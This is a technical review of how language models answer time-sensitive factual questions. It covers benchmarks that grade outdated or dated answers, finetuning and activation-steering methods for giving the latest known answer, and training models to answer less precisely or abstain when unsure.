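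Two of their examples show how the rule works. Asked how many countries belong to the United Nations, a model answered that there were 193 as of its cutoff in September 2021. The number was still 193, so the response passed Relaxed mode. It failed Strict mode because the graders found it unclear whether the information was still current. Another response said that, as of September 2021, Ali Daei was the first footballer to score 100 international goals. It passed both modes because nobody can replace him as the first.

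In the United Nations example, the model lost the point only because it added the date. A bare "193" would have passed in both modes. Strict mode accepts a date for facts that can't change, where the reader doesn't need one, and rejects it for facts that might have changed.

Scores can differ greatly between the two modes. GPT-4 got 46.4% in Relaxed mode and 28.6% in Strict mode. On questions whose answers typically change over several years, it fell from 35.2% to 4.0%, while on questions whose answers never change it fell only from 69.0% to 64.3%. OpenAI's Codex, an older model that gave short, direct answers, went from 29.6% to 28.0% on the slowly changing questions, so GPT-4 beats it there in Relaxed mode but loses by a wide margin in Strict mode. Vu and colleagues attribute GPT-4's overall drop mainly to its lack of current information, which led it to give "as of my knowledge cutoff"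 answers and to refuse. But refusals are marked wrong in both modes, so they can't explain a difference between them. The drop must come from responses with a correct main answer, and the dates are the most likely cause.

Strict mode is a reasonable test of whether a system has confirmed the current answer, which is what users of a search assistant want. But neither mode gives credit for falling back to an older correct answer. Once D has replaced C, the main answer in "C, as of 2022" is wrong, so the response fails both modes, just as "E" would. Two graders agreed on 96% of the Strict judgments they both made, which shows that the rule is easy to apply consistently but not that it ranks responses correctly.

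TDBench, introduced in *Harnessing Temporal Databases for Systematic Evaluation of Factual Time-Sensitive Question-Answering in LLMs* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2025), rewards correct dates. Its questions are generated from tables in which each row has a start date and an end date. For questions about the present, the researchers told models to give the answer and the month and year it became true, or to say "unsure". For example, a correct response about the king of the Netherlands is "Willem-Alexander, since April 2013". Time accuracy is the share of required dates that a response gets right. Questions about the present require only the start date, but some questions about the past require both the start and the end, so a response with one of them right gets 50%. A stricter joint score counts a response only if the answer and every required date are correct.

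On Wikipedia-based questions about the present, eight models gave the right answer 56.9% of the time on average, and both the right answer and the right date 35.2% of the time. Nearly four in ten of their correct answers therefore had a wrong or missing date. Requiring the right date also changed the ranking. GPT-4o had the most correct answers, at 73.9%, but got both the answer and the date right only 48.8% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B fell less, from 64.6% to 56.7%, and ranked first when both were required.

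The gap was wider for laws on same-sex couples' rights, where the averages were 83.5% and 40.7%. These questions ask whether something is legal or illegal, so a model can often guess right, and the date helps expose such guesses. On another question, seven of the eight models correctly said that Cheoyongmu, a Korean court dance, is on UNESCO's heritage list. Three of them gave the right year, 2009, and the other four gave 2011, 2015, 2019 and 2022.

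Kim, Wang and colleagues also asked eight models the questions from Mousavi and colleagues and told them to state the start date in each response. They then compared the automatic labels for 1,000 responses with those of human annotators, using F1 to measure agreement between labels rather than word overlap. For outdated answers, F1 rose from 0.73 to 0.91 when the automatic grader checked the dates. Part of this improvement may reflect the grading standard, because the researchers describe a fully correct response as having both the right answer and the right date. If the annotators applied that standard, a grader that ignored dates was bound to disagree with them.

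A fallback answer needs a year within the holder's term, rather than the start date that TDBench checks. Once D has taken over, "C, since 2021" is false because it implies that C is still in the post. "C, in 2022" remains true, even if the model doesn't know when C's term began. Many models that got the start date wrong could probably still have named a year within the term, so the 35.2% likely understates how often they could give a true dated answer. TDBench stores the start and end of each term, so a grader could accept any year between them. The grader would also have to separate "unsure" from a wrong name, since neither counts as correct in the published scores.

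### A measure of fallback itself

None of these scores shows how often a model that lacks the current answer gives the latest one it does know. The measure below is a new proposal that combines parts of the published methods. It doesn't come from any of the works cited, and the figures used to illustrate it are made up. It has four steps:

1. Take a question with a dated list of all its answers, and choose the target year.
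2. Ask the model about each year separately, as in "Who held the post in 2021?", ten times per year. Count a year as known if at least seven of the ten answers are correct.
3. Keep the question if the target year is unknown and at least one earlier year is known. The answer for the most recent known year is the latest supported answer.
4. Ask the plain question, without a year, and sort the response into one of four classes.

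If the model knows the holders up to C and the target answer is D, the response "C" counts as latest-known, "B" or "A" as older, "E" as invented, and a response that names nobody as refused. The measure reports each class's share of the questions kept in step 3, and the latest-known share is the fallback rate. "C, in 2022" counts as latest-known, though some benchmarks would count a dated answer as abstention. A true but less precise answer about the present, such as D's party, fits none of the four classes and needs a separate score.

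Step 2 adapts Zhao and colleagues' procedure for choosing training answers. They started at the model's cutoff year and worked backwards, sampling ten answers for each year until the overlap with the correct one exceeded 0.7. Requiring only one correct answer out of ten would be too lenient for a measurement. A model with a 30% chance of being right each time would meet that requirement in 97% of cases, but would get seven or more right only about 1% of the time. Seven is still an arbitrary threshold, so it would be wise to report results for several.

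A model might also answer C for every year. It would then answer correctly for 2021 and 2022 without having learned when C held the post. To catch this, the tester can check the model's answer for 2015, when the correct answer was A. If the model still answers C, the tester should leave the question out.

A simpler way to find questions whose target answer the model doesn't know is to choose ones whose answers changed after the cutoff. *Look It Up* (2025) did this for offices and similar roles, and its annotators checked each change against sources such as Wikipedia's revision histories and news reports. This method leaves out changes shortly before the cutoff that the training data barely cover, and it doesn't establish which earlier answer the model knows. Elbadry and colleagues use labels close to the four classes (the holder at the cutoff, earlier holders, unrecorded names and refusals),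 but they don't check whether the model ever learned who held the post at the cutoff.

The following example compares three imaginary models, X, Y and Z, on questions that passed step 3. For X and Y, the latest known answer was last correct one year before the target year, and the older answers were last correct four years before it. For Z, the latest known answer was last correct four years before the target year.

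| Model | Latest-known | Older | Invented | Refused | Maximum F1 | Decayed F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 60% | 20% | 20% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Y | 60% | 20% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.56 |
| Z | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0% | 0.80 | 0.33 |

X, Y and Z all have a target-year F1 of 0 because none of them gives the current answer. X and Y also tie on the other two scores, although X gives made-up answers to a fifth of the questions and Y declines to answer them. Z has the lowest decayed F1 but the highest fallback rate. It never falls back further than the most recent answer it learned, and the decayed score penalizes it for not having learned newer ones.

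A high fallback rate can arise partly by chance. If a model knows three earlier answers and picks one at random, it will give the latest of them a third of the time. If it knows only one, it can't give an older one. Comparisons of how often a model gives the latest answer it knows and how often it gives an older one should therefore use questions for which it knows at least two earlier answers, and should state the rates that random choice would produce.

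Models are also hard to compare because step 3 keeps different questions for each one. A model that recalls more of the target answers is left with questions that tend to be harder. The fairest comparison uses only questions that pass step 3 for both models and judges each model's responses against that model's own latest supported answer. The margin of error depends on the number of questions. With 200 questions, a fallback rate of 60% has a margin of about seven percentage points.

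Some responses will name D even though the model failed the test for D's years. Others will name a holder more recent than the latest supported answer. Either the model made a lucky guess or step 2 missed something the model knew. These responses belong in a separate count, and a large number of them would mean the knowledge test isn't working. A real holder who is missing from Wikidata, or listed there under another name, will look invented, so a person should check at least a sample of the responses classed as invented.

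The four shares don't show whether the model gave a date, so the latest-known and older classes each need splitting into responses with a true date, a false date and no date. Weighting the shares by the values from the previous section then gives a single score: 0.4 for a true dated answer, −1 for a false statement and 0 for a refusal. If X always gives a true date with its older correct answers, it scores 0.8 × 0.4 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.12 per question. If it never gives a date, every one of its responses is false as a statement about the present, and it scores −1. Y refuses where X invents an answer, so it scores 0.32 with dates and −0.80 without them.

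## Training experiments that teach the fallback

Most training research on time-sensitive questions tries to make models give newer answers. The most direct attempt to train fallback came in 2024, when Zhao and colleagues trained versions of Llama 2 to go back, year by year, to an answer the models could recall. Llama 2 is several generations old, and the later work covered here addresses other parts of the problem. Earlier research tried to prevent confusion between old and new answers during training itself.

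### Dates in the training text

In *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021), Dhingra and colleagues further trained T5, a Google model that learns by filling in blanks, on a million news articles for each year from 2010 to 2018. One version received each sentence with a prefix giving the year, such as "year: 2014", and another received the same sentences without it.

"Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases" introduced TempLAMA, a set of 50,310 fill-in-the-blank statements drawn from Wikidata, to compare models trained on news articles with and without dates. For example, the correct completion of "Cristiano Ronaldo plays for ___" is Real Madrid for 2012 and Juventus for 2019. For the years 2010 to 2018, F1 (out of 100) was 29.6 with dates in training and 28.1 without. For 2019 and 2020, which the news articles didn't cover, it was 22.2 and 19.8, respectively.

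The paper calls this smaller loss on unseen years, 7.4 points instead of 8.3, "graceful degradation". It is a weaker property than fallback. No version could name an answer that had changed after the training period, and the gain came from answers that had stayed the same. For the chair of the Federal Reserve in 2019, the undated version gave Janet Yellen, while the dated version gave Jerome Powell, who had taken over early in 2018 and still held the post. If Powell had left in 2019, the same behavior would have produced an outdated answer with no warning.

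Dhingra and colleagues also tested how confidence changes with time by taking the statements that each version had completed correctly for 2018 and moving the year in the question forward, from 2019 to 2029. The probability of the 2018 answer fell in every version. In the version trained with dates, it fell faster for facts that had several answers between 2010 and 2020 than for facts that had only one. A model like this has an estimate of s, the chance that an old answer still holds, and could use it to decide when a bare answer is safe, but the estimate is very rough. In a smaller test with 86 handwritten statements, the model was rightly most uncertain about things that change often, such as the city hosting the NBA All-Star Game. But after 2022 it also became less certain about things that never change, such as the location of the Space Needle.

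A model can fall back only to answers it has kept, and dates also helped the model keep older answers. When the researchers trained both versions further on a mix of 2019 news and older news, both improved on 2019. The undated version got worse on 2010 to 2018, but the dated version lost little on those years as long as the 2019 articles made up no more than 60% of the mix.

In *TiMoE*, Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025) trained six separate small models, each on two years' worth of web text from between 2013 and 2024, and combined their predictions. For a question about 2018, the system leaves out every model trained on later text. The best combinations were about 3% more accurate than ordinary models with 3 billion parameters on TSQA, a multiple-choice test that Faro and colleagues built partly from TAQA. Separating the periods lowered average accuracy on eight general tests to 49.6%, from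 52.5% for a single model trained on all the text. TSQA labels each wrong option as past, future or irrelevant, which distinguishes outdated answers from invented ones. But "past" covers both the previous holder of a post and one from ten years ago, and the model must always pick one of four options, so the test can't measure fallback.

### Questions whose answers keep changing

To study which year a model's answers come from, Zhao and colleagues needed questions with many past answers. They built TAQA from Wikipedia tables in four steps:

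1. They extracted the tables from a copy of English Wikipedia dated January 1, 2024, and kept the 17,932 that had a time column and information for every year from 2010 to 2023.
2. They showed GPT-4 the rows for 2010, 2020 and 2023 and asked it to write natural questions about single columns, without mentioning a date. This gave 96,309 questions.
3. They read each year's answers directly from the table and dropped questions with fewer than five different answers since 2000.
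4. They removed near-duplicates. They also kept only a tenth of the questions whose answers were numbers or very common, so that a model couldn't do well by repeating frequent answers.

This left 20,148 questions, of which 10,148 were for training, 1,000 for development and 9,000 for testing. All questions from the same Wikipedia page went into the same group. The researchers checked 200 questions by hand and found 185 correct. A typical question is "Which team won the UEFA Europa League?", for which the 2022 answer is Eintracht Frankfurt.

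Llama 2's answers matched 2019 best, although its cutoff was September 2022. To find out whether it knew newer answers, the researchers changed only the prompt. The original prompt contained five worked examples about stable facts, such as the capital of France. The researchers tried adding "as of year 2022", replacing the examples with five time-sensitive questions and their 2022 answers, and doing both. The table gives the target-year, decayed and maximum F1 scores (defined in the previous section) for the largest model, which has 70 billion parameters.

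| Prompt | Target-year F1 (2022) | Decayed F1 | Maximum F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable examples, no year | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| Stable examples, with the year | 24.4 | 37.9 | 52.8 |
| Time-sensitive examples, no year | 27.6 | 40.2 | 53.6 |
| Time-sensitive examples, with the year | 27.4 | 40.3 | 54.1 |

The model already knew many newer answers, since no training took place between the first row and the others. Five examples with current answers worked slightly better than naming the year, and adding the year to them made almost no difference. But the maximum score fell with every prompt that asked for 2022, because some responses went from being correct for an earlier year to being correct for no year. Fallback should help in these cases, because the model lacks the 2022 answer and the prompt pushes it to give one anyway.

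Putting "as of year 2022" in the prompt doesn't produce a reliable dated answer, because the year stays 2022 even when the model recalls only who held a post in 2020.

### Finetuning to a single year

Prompts take up space, and ordinary users don't write five examples before each question. Zhao and colleagues therefore turned to finetuning, or training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In target-year finetuning, the model receives TAQA questions with no date and learns to give the 2022 answers. They hoped it would also give 2022 answers to questions it hadn't trained on.

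They avoided training the model on facts it didn't know, since that could teach it to make up answers. For each training question, they sampled ten answers using the prompt with the year and the time-sensitive examples, then kept the 5,000 questions whose samples overlapped most with the correct answer. This helped only a little. The 13-billion-parameter model's target-year F1 was 20.5 when trained on the selected questions, compared with 19.5 for 5,000 random questions and 19.8 for the full training set.

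Finetuning the 70B model to 2022 raised its target-year F1 from 17.2 to 27.9, a relative gain of 62%. That is only half a point more than the best combined prompt, but the finetuned model needs no date or examples in its prompt. Two control experiments suggest that the choice of answers mattered, not just practice at answering briefly. Finetuning on ordinary trivia questions moved the model towards 2017, and finetuning on TAQA questions with answers from random years didn't move it to a recent year.

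The same method can make a model answer as of an earlier year. Finetuning to 2010 raised F1 for that year to 2.8 times its original level. Of the six target years the researchers tried, models finetuned to 2019 scored highest on their target year. Models finetuned to 2010 or 2015 also scored higher on their target years than models finetuned to 2022 or 2023 did on theirs. This fits with the thin coverage of recent events in training data.

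Zhao and colleagues describe the result as a change in the model's internal sense of time. The scores don't support a claim that strong. Van Adrichem and colleagues later finetuned eight models on shifted years, and the year implied by the model's verb tenses moved to the target in only one of them.

### Going back one year at a time

Target-year finetuning treats every question as if the model should know the 2022 answer. Adaptive finetuning, the version that trains fallback, chooses a separate year for each question. Suppose that a model has a cutoff at the end of 2023 and knows C but not D. The procedure then works as follows:

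1. Ask the question with "as of year 2023" and sample ten answers.
2. Compare the samples with D, the correct answer for 2023. If their F1 overlap is above 0.7, stop and use 2023. Here the model doesn't know D, so the samples fall short.
3. Repeat this for 2022. The samples now match C, so the search stops.
4. Train the model to respond to the plain question with "Based on my latest knowledge for this question from year 2022" and then the answer, C.

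For Llama 2, the search began at 2022. The researchers used the answer key only to make training examples and to score the tests. Because they trained the model on the whole response, including the year, it had to learn to choose a year from the question alone. If it learns this well, it gives the response needed for fallback.

The F1 threshold of 0.7 is too low for some questions. The names of two editions of the Producers Guild Awards can have an F1 of 0.75 against each other, so a model that knows only the 2021 edition could pass the test for 2022. The training example would then contain a 2022 answer that the model didn't know, which the search is meant to prevent.

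Zhao and colleagues compared the untuned model, target-year finetuning and adaptive finetuning at three model sizes.

| Model and training | Target-year F1 (2022) | Decayed F1 | Maximum F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, untuned | 17.2 | 34.1 | 55.9 |
| 70B, finetuned to 2022 | 27.9 | 40.7 | 55.4 |
| 70B, adaptive | 25.7 | 40.0 | 57.9 |
| 13B, untuned | 13.0 | 25.6 | 45.5 |
| 13B, finetuned to 2022 | 20.5 | 31.8 | 46.5 |
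| 13B, adaptive | 18.9 | 32.0 | 50.2 |
| 7B, untuned | 10.4 | 21.6 | 41.1 |
| 7B, finetuned to 2022 | 17.6 | 28.5 | 43.1 |
| 7B, adaptive | 17.3 | 28.8 | 44.9 |

At every size, adaptive finetuning gave up some current answers and gained answers that had been correct at some time. On the decayed score it was slightly ahead for the two smaller models and slightly behind for the largest. With 9,000 test questions, differences of 0.2 or 0.3 points could easily be chance. The gains in maximum F1 are too large for that. (For the 13B model finetuned to 2022, the paper gives a maximum of 46.5 in one place and 45.5 in another, but adaptive finetuning is well ahead of both.)

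F1 is roughly the share of answers that are correct, so the difference between maximum and target-year F1 is roughly the share that were correct only for another year.

| 70B model | Correct for 2022 | Correct only for another year | Never correct, or no answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 17.2% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| Finetuned to 2022 | 27.9% | 27.5% | 44.6% |
| Adaptive | 25.7% | 32.2% | 42.1% |

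Target-year finetuning turned older answers into current ones but barely changed the share of responses that were not correct for any year. Compared with that model, the adaptive one gave about two fewer current answers per hundred questions, two or three fewer never-correct ones, and nearly five more from other years. So about half of the extra older answers replaced current ones, and the other half replaced never-correct ones.

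A model that fell back perfectly would lose no current answers, because it would give an earlier answer only when it didn't know the latest one. This loss suggests that the model sometimes chose too early a year, but it could also come from the format, since writing a sentence about a year before answering may itself affect accuracy. Testing a model that always wrote "from year 2022" and then the 2022 answer would have separated the two explanations, but the published comparison doesn't include such a model.

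### What the scores left out

Zhao and colleagues scored an adaptive response only on the text after "the answer is:" and ignored the year before it, so a false year did not lower the score. Under the values in the earlier expected-value example (1 for the current answer, 0.4 for an older answer with a true date and −1 for a false statement), an older answer with a false year would score −1 instead of 0.4.

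With those values, the 70B model finetuned to 2022 averages −0.44 per question, because it gives all its older answers without a year, which makes them false as statements about 2022. The adaptive model averages −0.04 if every year it gives with a correct answer is right. If its years are wrong as often as in the tests by Kim, Wang and colleagues, where nearly four in ten correct answers had a wrong or missing start date, it averages about −0.40, and most of the benefit of fallback is gone. That estimate may be too pessimistic, because a start date is harder to recall than a single year within someone's term. But the accuracy of the stated years could matter far more than the two points of target-year F1 that the method loses.

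In *Engram Injection*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) found that learning which version of a fact applies at a given time can be much harder for a model than learning both versions. They stored made-up personal facts, such as a preference that changes from Boston to Seattle, in small sets of extra weights attached to a 3-billion-parameter model, and gave the model the current time as numbers. With one set of weights, the model could recall 92 of 100 facts. In tests at times used in training, the best training method made the new value more probable in 95% of cases after a change, and the old value more probable in 99% of cases before it.

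They then tested the model at an elapsed time of seven days, which they had kept out of training, using 62 pairs of questions, one before and one after a change. The model answered none of the pairs correctly. With the full dated history in the prompt, it got 59 pairs right, and with a search that retrieved four dated records, it got all 62. Years written in words are far more common in training text than this artificial clock, so Llama 2 may handle dates better than these results suggest. Still, when an adaptive model answers C, that doesn't show it has learned when C held the post.

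The published scores also don't show whether an older answer was the latest one the model knew, though the decayed score provides some evidence. Dividing each 70B model's extra credit for answers from other years by the share of those answers gives an average credit of about 0.44 for the adaptive model, 0.47 for the model finetuned to 2022 and 0.44 for the untuned model. An answer between three and four years out of date gets about that much credit, so the adaptive model's older answers were probably no closer to 2022 than those of the other two.

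This could mean that the model went back further than it needed to, but many of its extra older answers probably came from harder questions, for which the latest answer it knew may have been old. The fallback rate proposed in the previous section could distinguish these cases. The search in adaptive finetuning already collects most of the information needed to calculate that rate. Running the search on the test questions would have found the latest year for which the model knew each answer, to compare with the answer and year in its response.

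### No room for a refusal

In the calculation above, refusing every question would score zero, and even the most favorable result for the adaptive model was slightly below that. The cause is the 42% of responses that were never correct or gave no answer. Some of these may have been refusals, but every training example ends in an answer, so the model has no refusals to learn from. When it doesn't know the answer for any year, it should say "I don't know". If all of the 42% are currently invented answers, replacing half of them with "I don't know" would raise the model's average score by about 0.21.

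This kind of finetuning may even remove refusals a model already makes. Govindan and colleagues repeated target-year finetuning on the 13B model and counted "I don't know" responses to 1,000 TAQA questions. The untuned model gave 110 when the question had no year and 64 when it had one, while the finetuned model gave 3. The researchers suspected overconfidence but didn't test other years or models. They also saw the count fall sharply when they went through the training examples three times instead of twice.

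A model can raise its maximum F1 by guessing, so part of a finetuned model's gain over an untuned one may come from refusing less often. This matters less when comparing adaptive with target-year finetuning, since both train the model to answer every question.

Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *When Silence Is Golden*, trained models to decline questions about time. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model produces several responses and training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Most of their experiments gave the model a passage to read, and the correct response was "No Answer" when the passage didn't contain the answer. Apart from a small formatting bonus, an exactly correct answer earned a reward of 2 and a correct "No Answer" earned 1. Answering an unanswerable question or declining an answerable one earned 0.

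This reward wouldn't teach fallback if a developer used it on questions such as "Who holds the post?" without a passage. The question always has a correct answer, so "No Answer" would never earn anything, and a model that doesn't know D would do best to guess. "C, in 2022" would earn no more than an invented name unless it happened to share words with the correct answer. To train fallback, a developer could use the values in the expected-value example as the reward, but none of the experiments described here used them.

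### Adding a year to the model's internal state

Finetuning changes a model permanently and needs thousands of examples. In 2025, Govindan and colleagues tried to get the same effect without training, with activation engineering. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes the next one a long list of numbers for each word or part of a word. Activation engineering changes these numbers while the model is producing an answer.

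To move a model towards 2022, the researchers ran the text "2022" through it, recorded the activations at a chosen layer, and multiplied them by a fixed factor. When the model processed a user's question, they added the resulting vector at the same layer, at the start of the question. In a variant, they also subtracted a smaller multiple of the activations for the word "recent". They tried adding vectors at one layer or, with smaller factors, at several consecutive layers.

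In one example, the 7B version of Llama 2 named Yoshihide Suga, who left office in 2021, when asked for the current prime minister of Japan. Adding the vector for 2022 changed its answer to Fumio Kishida, which was correct for that year and which the model had also learned.

The researchers first compared methods on the filtered set of 1,000 TAQA questions described in the previous section. For 2022, the best vectors gave target-year F1 scores of 28.2, 24.4 and 31.6 for the 7B, 13B and 70B models, while finetuning gave 24.4, 24.5 and 29.4. This comparison favors the vectors, because the researchers tried many layers and reported the best result on the same questions. They then ran the multi-layer version, with "recent" subtracted, on all 9,000 test questions. Each cell shows target-year F1 for 2022, followed by maximum F1.

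| Method | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question without a year | 9.6 / 38.0 | 9.8 / 34.7 | 13.0 / 43.0 |
| Question with the year | 11.0 / 34.6 | 11.7 / 34.0 | 16.0 / 35.5 |
| Finetuned to 2022 | 12.0 / 41.0 | 13.7 / 39.0 | 17.7 / 46.8 |
| Vector for 2022 added | 12.3 / 37.9 | 12.9 / 31.5 | 19.1 / 42.4 |

The vectors roughly matched finetuning on the target year and beat it on the largest model. That lead probably overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers lacked the computing power to finetune all of the 70B model's weights and trained only a small set of added weights instead. They expect full finetuning to do better than the vectors. All the scores are also lower than those Zhao and colleagues reported for the same models and questions, so they can safely be compared only within the table.

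Finetuning was ahead by 3 to 7.5 points on maximum F1. Fewer refusals may explain some of this, but the vectors also didn't raise the maximum above the plain question's. They made more answers current but didn't increase the number that were correct for at least one year. On the 70B model, naming the year in the question did even worse, lowering the maximum by 7.5 points.

Neither result is surprising, since a vector for 2022 pushes the answer to every question towards 2022, whether or not the model knows the answer for that year. A developer could add the vector for 2022, then 2021 and so on, and accept the first year for which repeated samples agree. This would resemble the search in adaptive finetuning but wouldn't need an answer key. Govindan and colleagues didn't try it. It would fail on a model that confidently answers C for every year.

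The method is faster to set up than finetuning, but it slows down every response. Making a vector took about 0.05 seconds, while finetuning took 10 to 30 minutes on expensive hardware. But adding vectors at several layers made the model about 2.5 times slower, with a ten-token input to the 70B model taking 4.9 seconds instead of 2.0. For a widely used assistant, the extra compute for these slower responses would soon exceed that of a single round of finetuning.

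In a follow-up, *Identifying Temporal Features within Transcoders for Time Sensitive Factual Recall* (2026), Govindan, Pagnucco and Song looked for the parts of a model that represent particular years. They used transcoders, which replace part of each layer with a larger set of features that are easier to interpret. In Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, they found 31 features that became active for any year between 2020 and 2024, and about 40 more for each individual year. Some responded to events as well as numbers, including one for language about the coronavirus pandemic.

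The 31 shared features matter for recalling dated facts. When the researchers reversed them, F1 on questions that named the year 2020 fell from 0.91 to 0.38, while reversing 31 random features lowered it only to 0.74. Strengthening the features for one year worked less well. On questions without a year, it raised F1 for 2022 from 0.02 to 0.15, while stating the year in the question gave 0.42. F1 for 2024 rose only from 0.08 to 0.09. The researchers scored these responses against the model's own answers because small models don't know many of the true ones, so F1 here measures how far the answers moved towards a year, not how often they were right. The researchers call the results suboptimal and suggest that the question's wording, which still asks about the present, may work against the added year.

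## Experiments on giving a less precise answer instead of a guess

Adaptive finetuning didn't allow refusals, so its results don't directly compare an older answer with "I don't know". Other experiments do compare a weaker but true answer with both a guess and a refusal, although the weaker answer is less precise rather than older. For example, a model that can't recall someone's full date of birth gives only the year. The trade-off is similar to the one in fallback, because the year is more likely to be right than a guess at the exact day and more useful than no answer.

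### Answer keys with several levels of precision

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap*, asked ChatGPT several times when the professor Mark Bils was born. Its answers included March 22, May 19 and August 15, all in 1958. The correct date is December 1, 1958, so all three were wrong, although the model seems to have learned the year. The answer "1958" would have been correct, but a grader using an ordinary answer key would mark it wrong too.

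Their benchmark, GRANOLA-EQ, lists several correct answers to each question, from the most precise to the least. For the headquarters of the Guildhall School of Music and Drama, these could be the Barbican Centre, London and the UK. A language model wrote the less precise answers from short Wikidata descriptions. The benchmark has 12,452 questions with an average of 2.9 answers each, and two scores:

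- Accuracy is the share of answers that match any level of the key.
- Informativeness is exp(−λ(i−1)), where i is the level that the answer matches and level 1 is the most precise. Wrong answers and refusals score 0.

The constant λ sets how fast the credit falls. At λ = 0.22, each level multiplies the credit by 0.8, as each year does in Zhao and colleagues' decayed F1. Informativeness also shares a weakness with decayed F1, which is that it does not penalize a model for guessing instead of refusing.

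Yona and colleagues also proposed decoding with response aggregation (DRAG), a way to produce less precise answers. It samples several answers to a question, then asks a language model for the most specific answer consistent with all of them. The three dates for Bils become "1958", and Hamburg, Bonn and Berlin become "Germany". If the samples have nothing useful in common, the output is "I don't know".

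With DRAG, the accuracy of two Google models was nearly 20 percentage points higher on the new answer key than on an ordinary one. With ordinary decoding, the difference was about 5 points. Each difference comes from grading the same answers with two keys, so these figures don't show that DRAG beats ordinary decoding by 20 points. The table compares the methods directly for the smaller model, PaLM 2-M. Yona and colleagues put the share of wrong answers at 35 to 37% for both DRAG and a prompt that allowed "I don't know". The table uses 36%, and its first column is calculated by subtraction.

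| Method | Correct, most precise | Correct, less precise | Wrong | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary decoding | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0% |
| "I don't know" prompt | 39% | 5% | 36% | 20% |
| DRAG | 37% | 20% | 36% | 7% |

Both methods removed about the same number of errors. The prompt did so by making the model refuse, while DRAG mostly made it give less precise answers, including to some questions it would otherwise have answered exactly. If a less precise answer is worth 0.4 and an error costs 1, as in the earlier expected-value example, ordinary decoding averages −0.03, the prompt 0.05 and DRAG 0.09. The difference between the last two could be due to rounding.

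Some of DRAG's correct answers may also be guesses. Yona and colleagues point out that a model could guess "Russia" as a birthplace from a Russian-sounding name, but the city would be much harder to guess.

In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) used the same kind of key to make answers more precise. When a model gave a correct but imprecise answer, they trained it on a more precise one from the key, and when it was wrong, they trained it to say "I don't know". A second stage rewarded precise answers and penalized errors. This raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on GRANOLA-EQ from 61% to 75%. The first stage doesn't check whether the model can recall the more precise answer.

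### Training a model to choose how precise to be

DRAG needs many samples for every question a user asks. Ellinger and Groh (2026), in *Teaching Language Models to Adapt Answer Granularity to Their Confidence*, used the samples only during training, so that the finished model would need just one response. They collected the dates and places of birth and death of 1,640 well-known people and kept a tenth of the people for testing. For each training question, they did the following:

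1. They sampled 20 answers from the model.
2. They looked for the most precise value that at least 16 of the answers shared.
3. If there was one, they rewrote the model's own answers to give that value and trained the model on them.
4. If at least 16 answers were usable but no value was common to 16 of them, they trained the model to say "I don't know".

Before training, for example, Gemma 4 answered that the director David Lean died on April 20, 1991, but the correct date is April 16. All 20 sampled answers placed his death in April 1991, and after training the model gave only the month and year.

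This procedure doesn't check whether the shared value is true. Ellinger and Groh also added 69 to 85 training examples per model from GRANOLA-EQ, for which the model had to rank the correct answer above 20 wrong ones.

Their utility score gives −1 for an error and 0 for a refusal. A correct answer earns credit for how much it narrows down the possibilities:

G = log(U₀ / U) / log(U₀ / U*)

For dates, U₀ is the range before any answer, set at 1,000 years. U is the range that the answer leaves open, and U* is the smallest range, one day. A correct full date scores 1, a month 0.73, a year 0.54, a decade 0.36 and a century 0.18. The score for a year, for example, is log(1,000) / log(365,000). For places, a city scores 1, a region 0.80, a country about 0.5 and a continent 0.18.

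The table gives the average utility for dates, then for places. "Best fixed level" means reducing all of the original model's answers to the same precision, such as the year or the country. The researchers chose the level that scored highest on the test questions, which gives this method an advantage.

| Method | LFM2.5, 1.2B | Ministral 3, 3B | Qwen3.5, 9B | Gemma 4, 31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | −0.74 / −0.34 | −0.24 / −0.12 | 0.20 / −0.19 | −0.03 / 0.19 |
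| Prompt: refuse if unsure | −0.71 / −0.28 | −0.20 / −0.09 | 0.20 / −0.08 | 0.12 / 0.21 |
| Prompt: be less precise if unsure | −0.74 / −0.33 | −0.20 / −0.25 | 0.22 / −0.17 | 0.07 / 0.33 |
| DRAG | −0.36 / −0.35 | −0.33 / 0.17 | 0.36 / 0.18 | 0.20 / 0.20 |
| Best fixed level | 0.03 / −0.08 | 0.15 / −0.04 | 0.29 / −0.08 | 0.30 / 0.19 |
| Finetuned | 0.03 / 0.10 | 0.30 / 0.05 | 0.38 / 0.12 | 0.16 / 0.17 |

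A model that refused every question would score 0. Six of the eight scores are below 0 before finetuning, and all eight are above 0 afterwards, though LFM's score for dates is only slightly above 0.

It is less certain whether the models learned to choose the right precision for each question. Finetuning clearly beat the best fixed level of precision in three of eight comparisons (Ministral on dates, and LFM and Qwen on places). It did clearly worse for Gemma on dates, where always giving only the year would have scored almost twice as much. The other four differences could be due to chance. On places, a prompt asking Gemma to be less precise when unsure also beat finetuning.

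A control experiment on LFM suggests that agreement between samples matters. Ellinger and Groh trained one version of the model on single answers, rewritten in the same way but without looking for a value shared between samples. This version did slightly worse than the original model, while training on shared values raised LFM's score for dates from −0.74 to 0.04.

### How much of the gain comes from refusals

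Ellinger and Groh also report the scores with no penalty for errors. The difference between the two scores is the share of wrong answers, so together they show how often each model was correct, was wrong or gave no answer. Each cell below lists those three percentages in that order.

| Model | Dates, original | Dates, finetuned | Places, original | Places, finetuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM | 14 / 86 / 1 | 56 / 14 / 30 | 31 / 65 / 4 | 48 / 8 / 44 |
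| Ministral | 38 / 61 / 0 | 70 / 10 / 20 | 44 / 56 / 0 | 32 / 6 / 62 |
| Qwen | 61 / 39 / 0 | 70 / 19 / 10 | 40 / 59 / 0 | 65 / 18 / 17 |
| Gemma | 50 / 48 / 2 | 63 / 36 / 2 | 59 / 40 / 1 | 61 / 39 / 0 |

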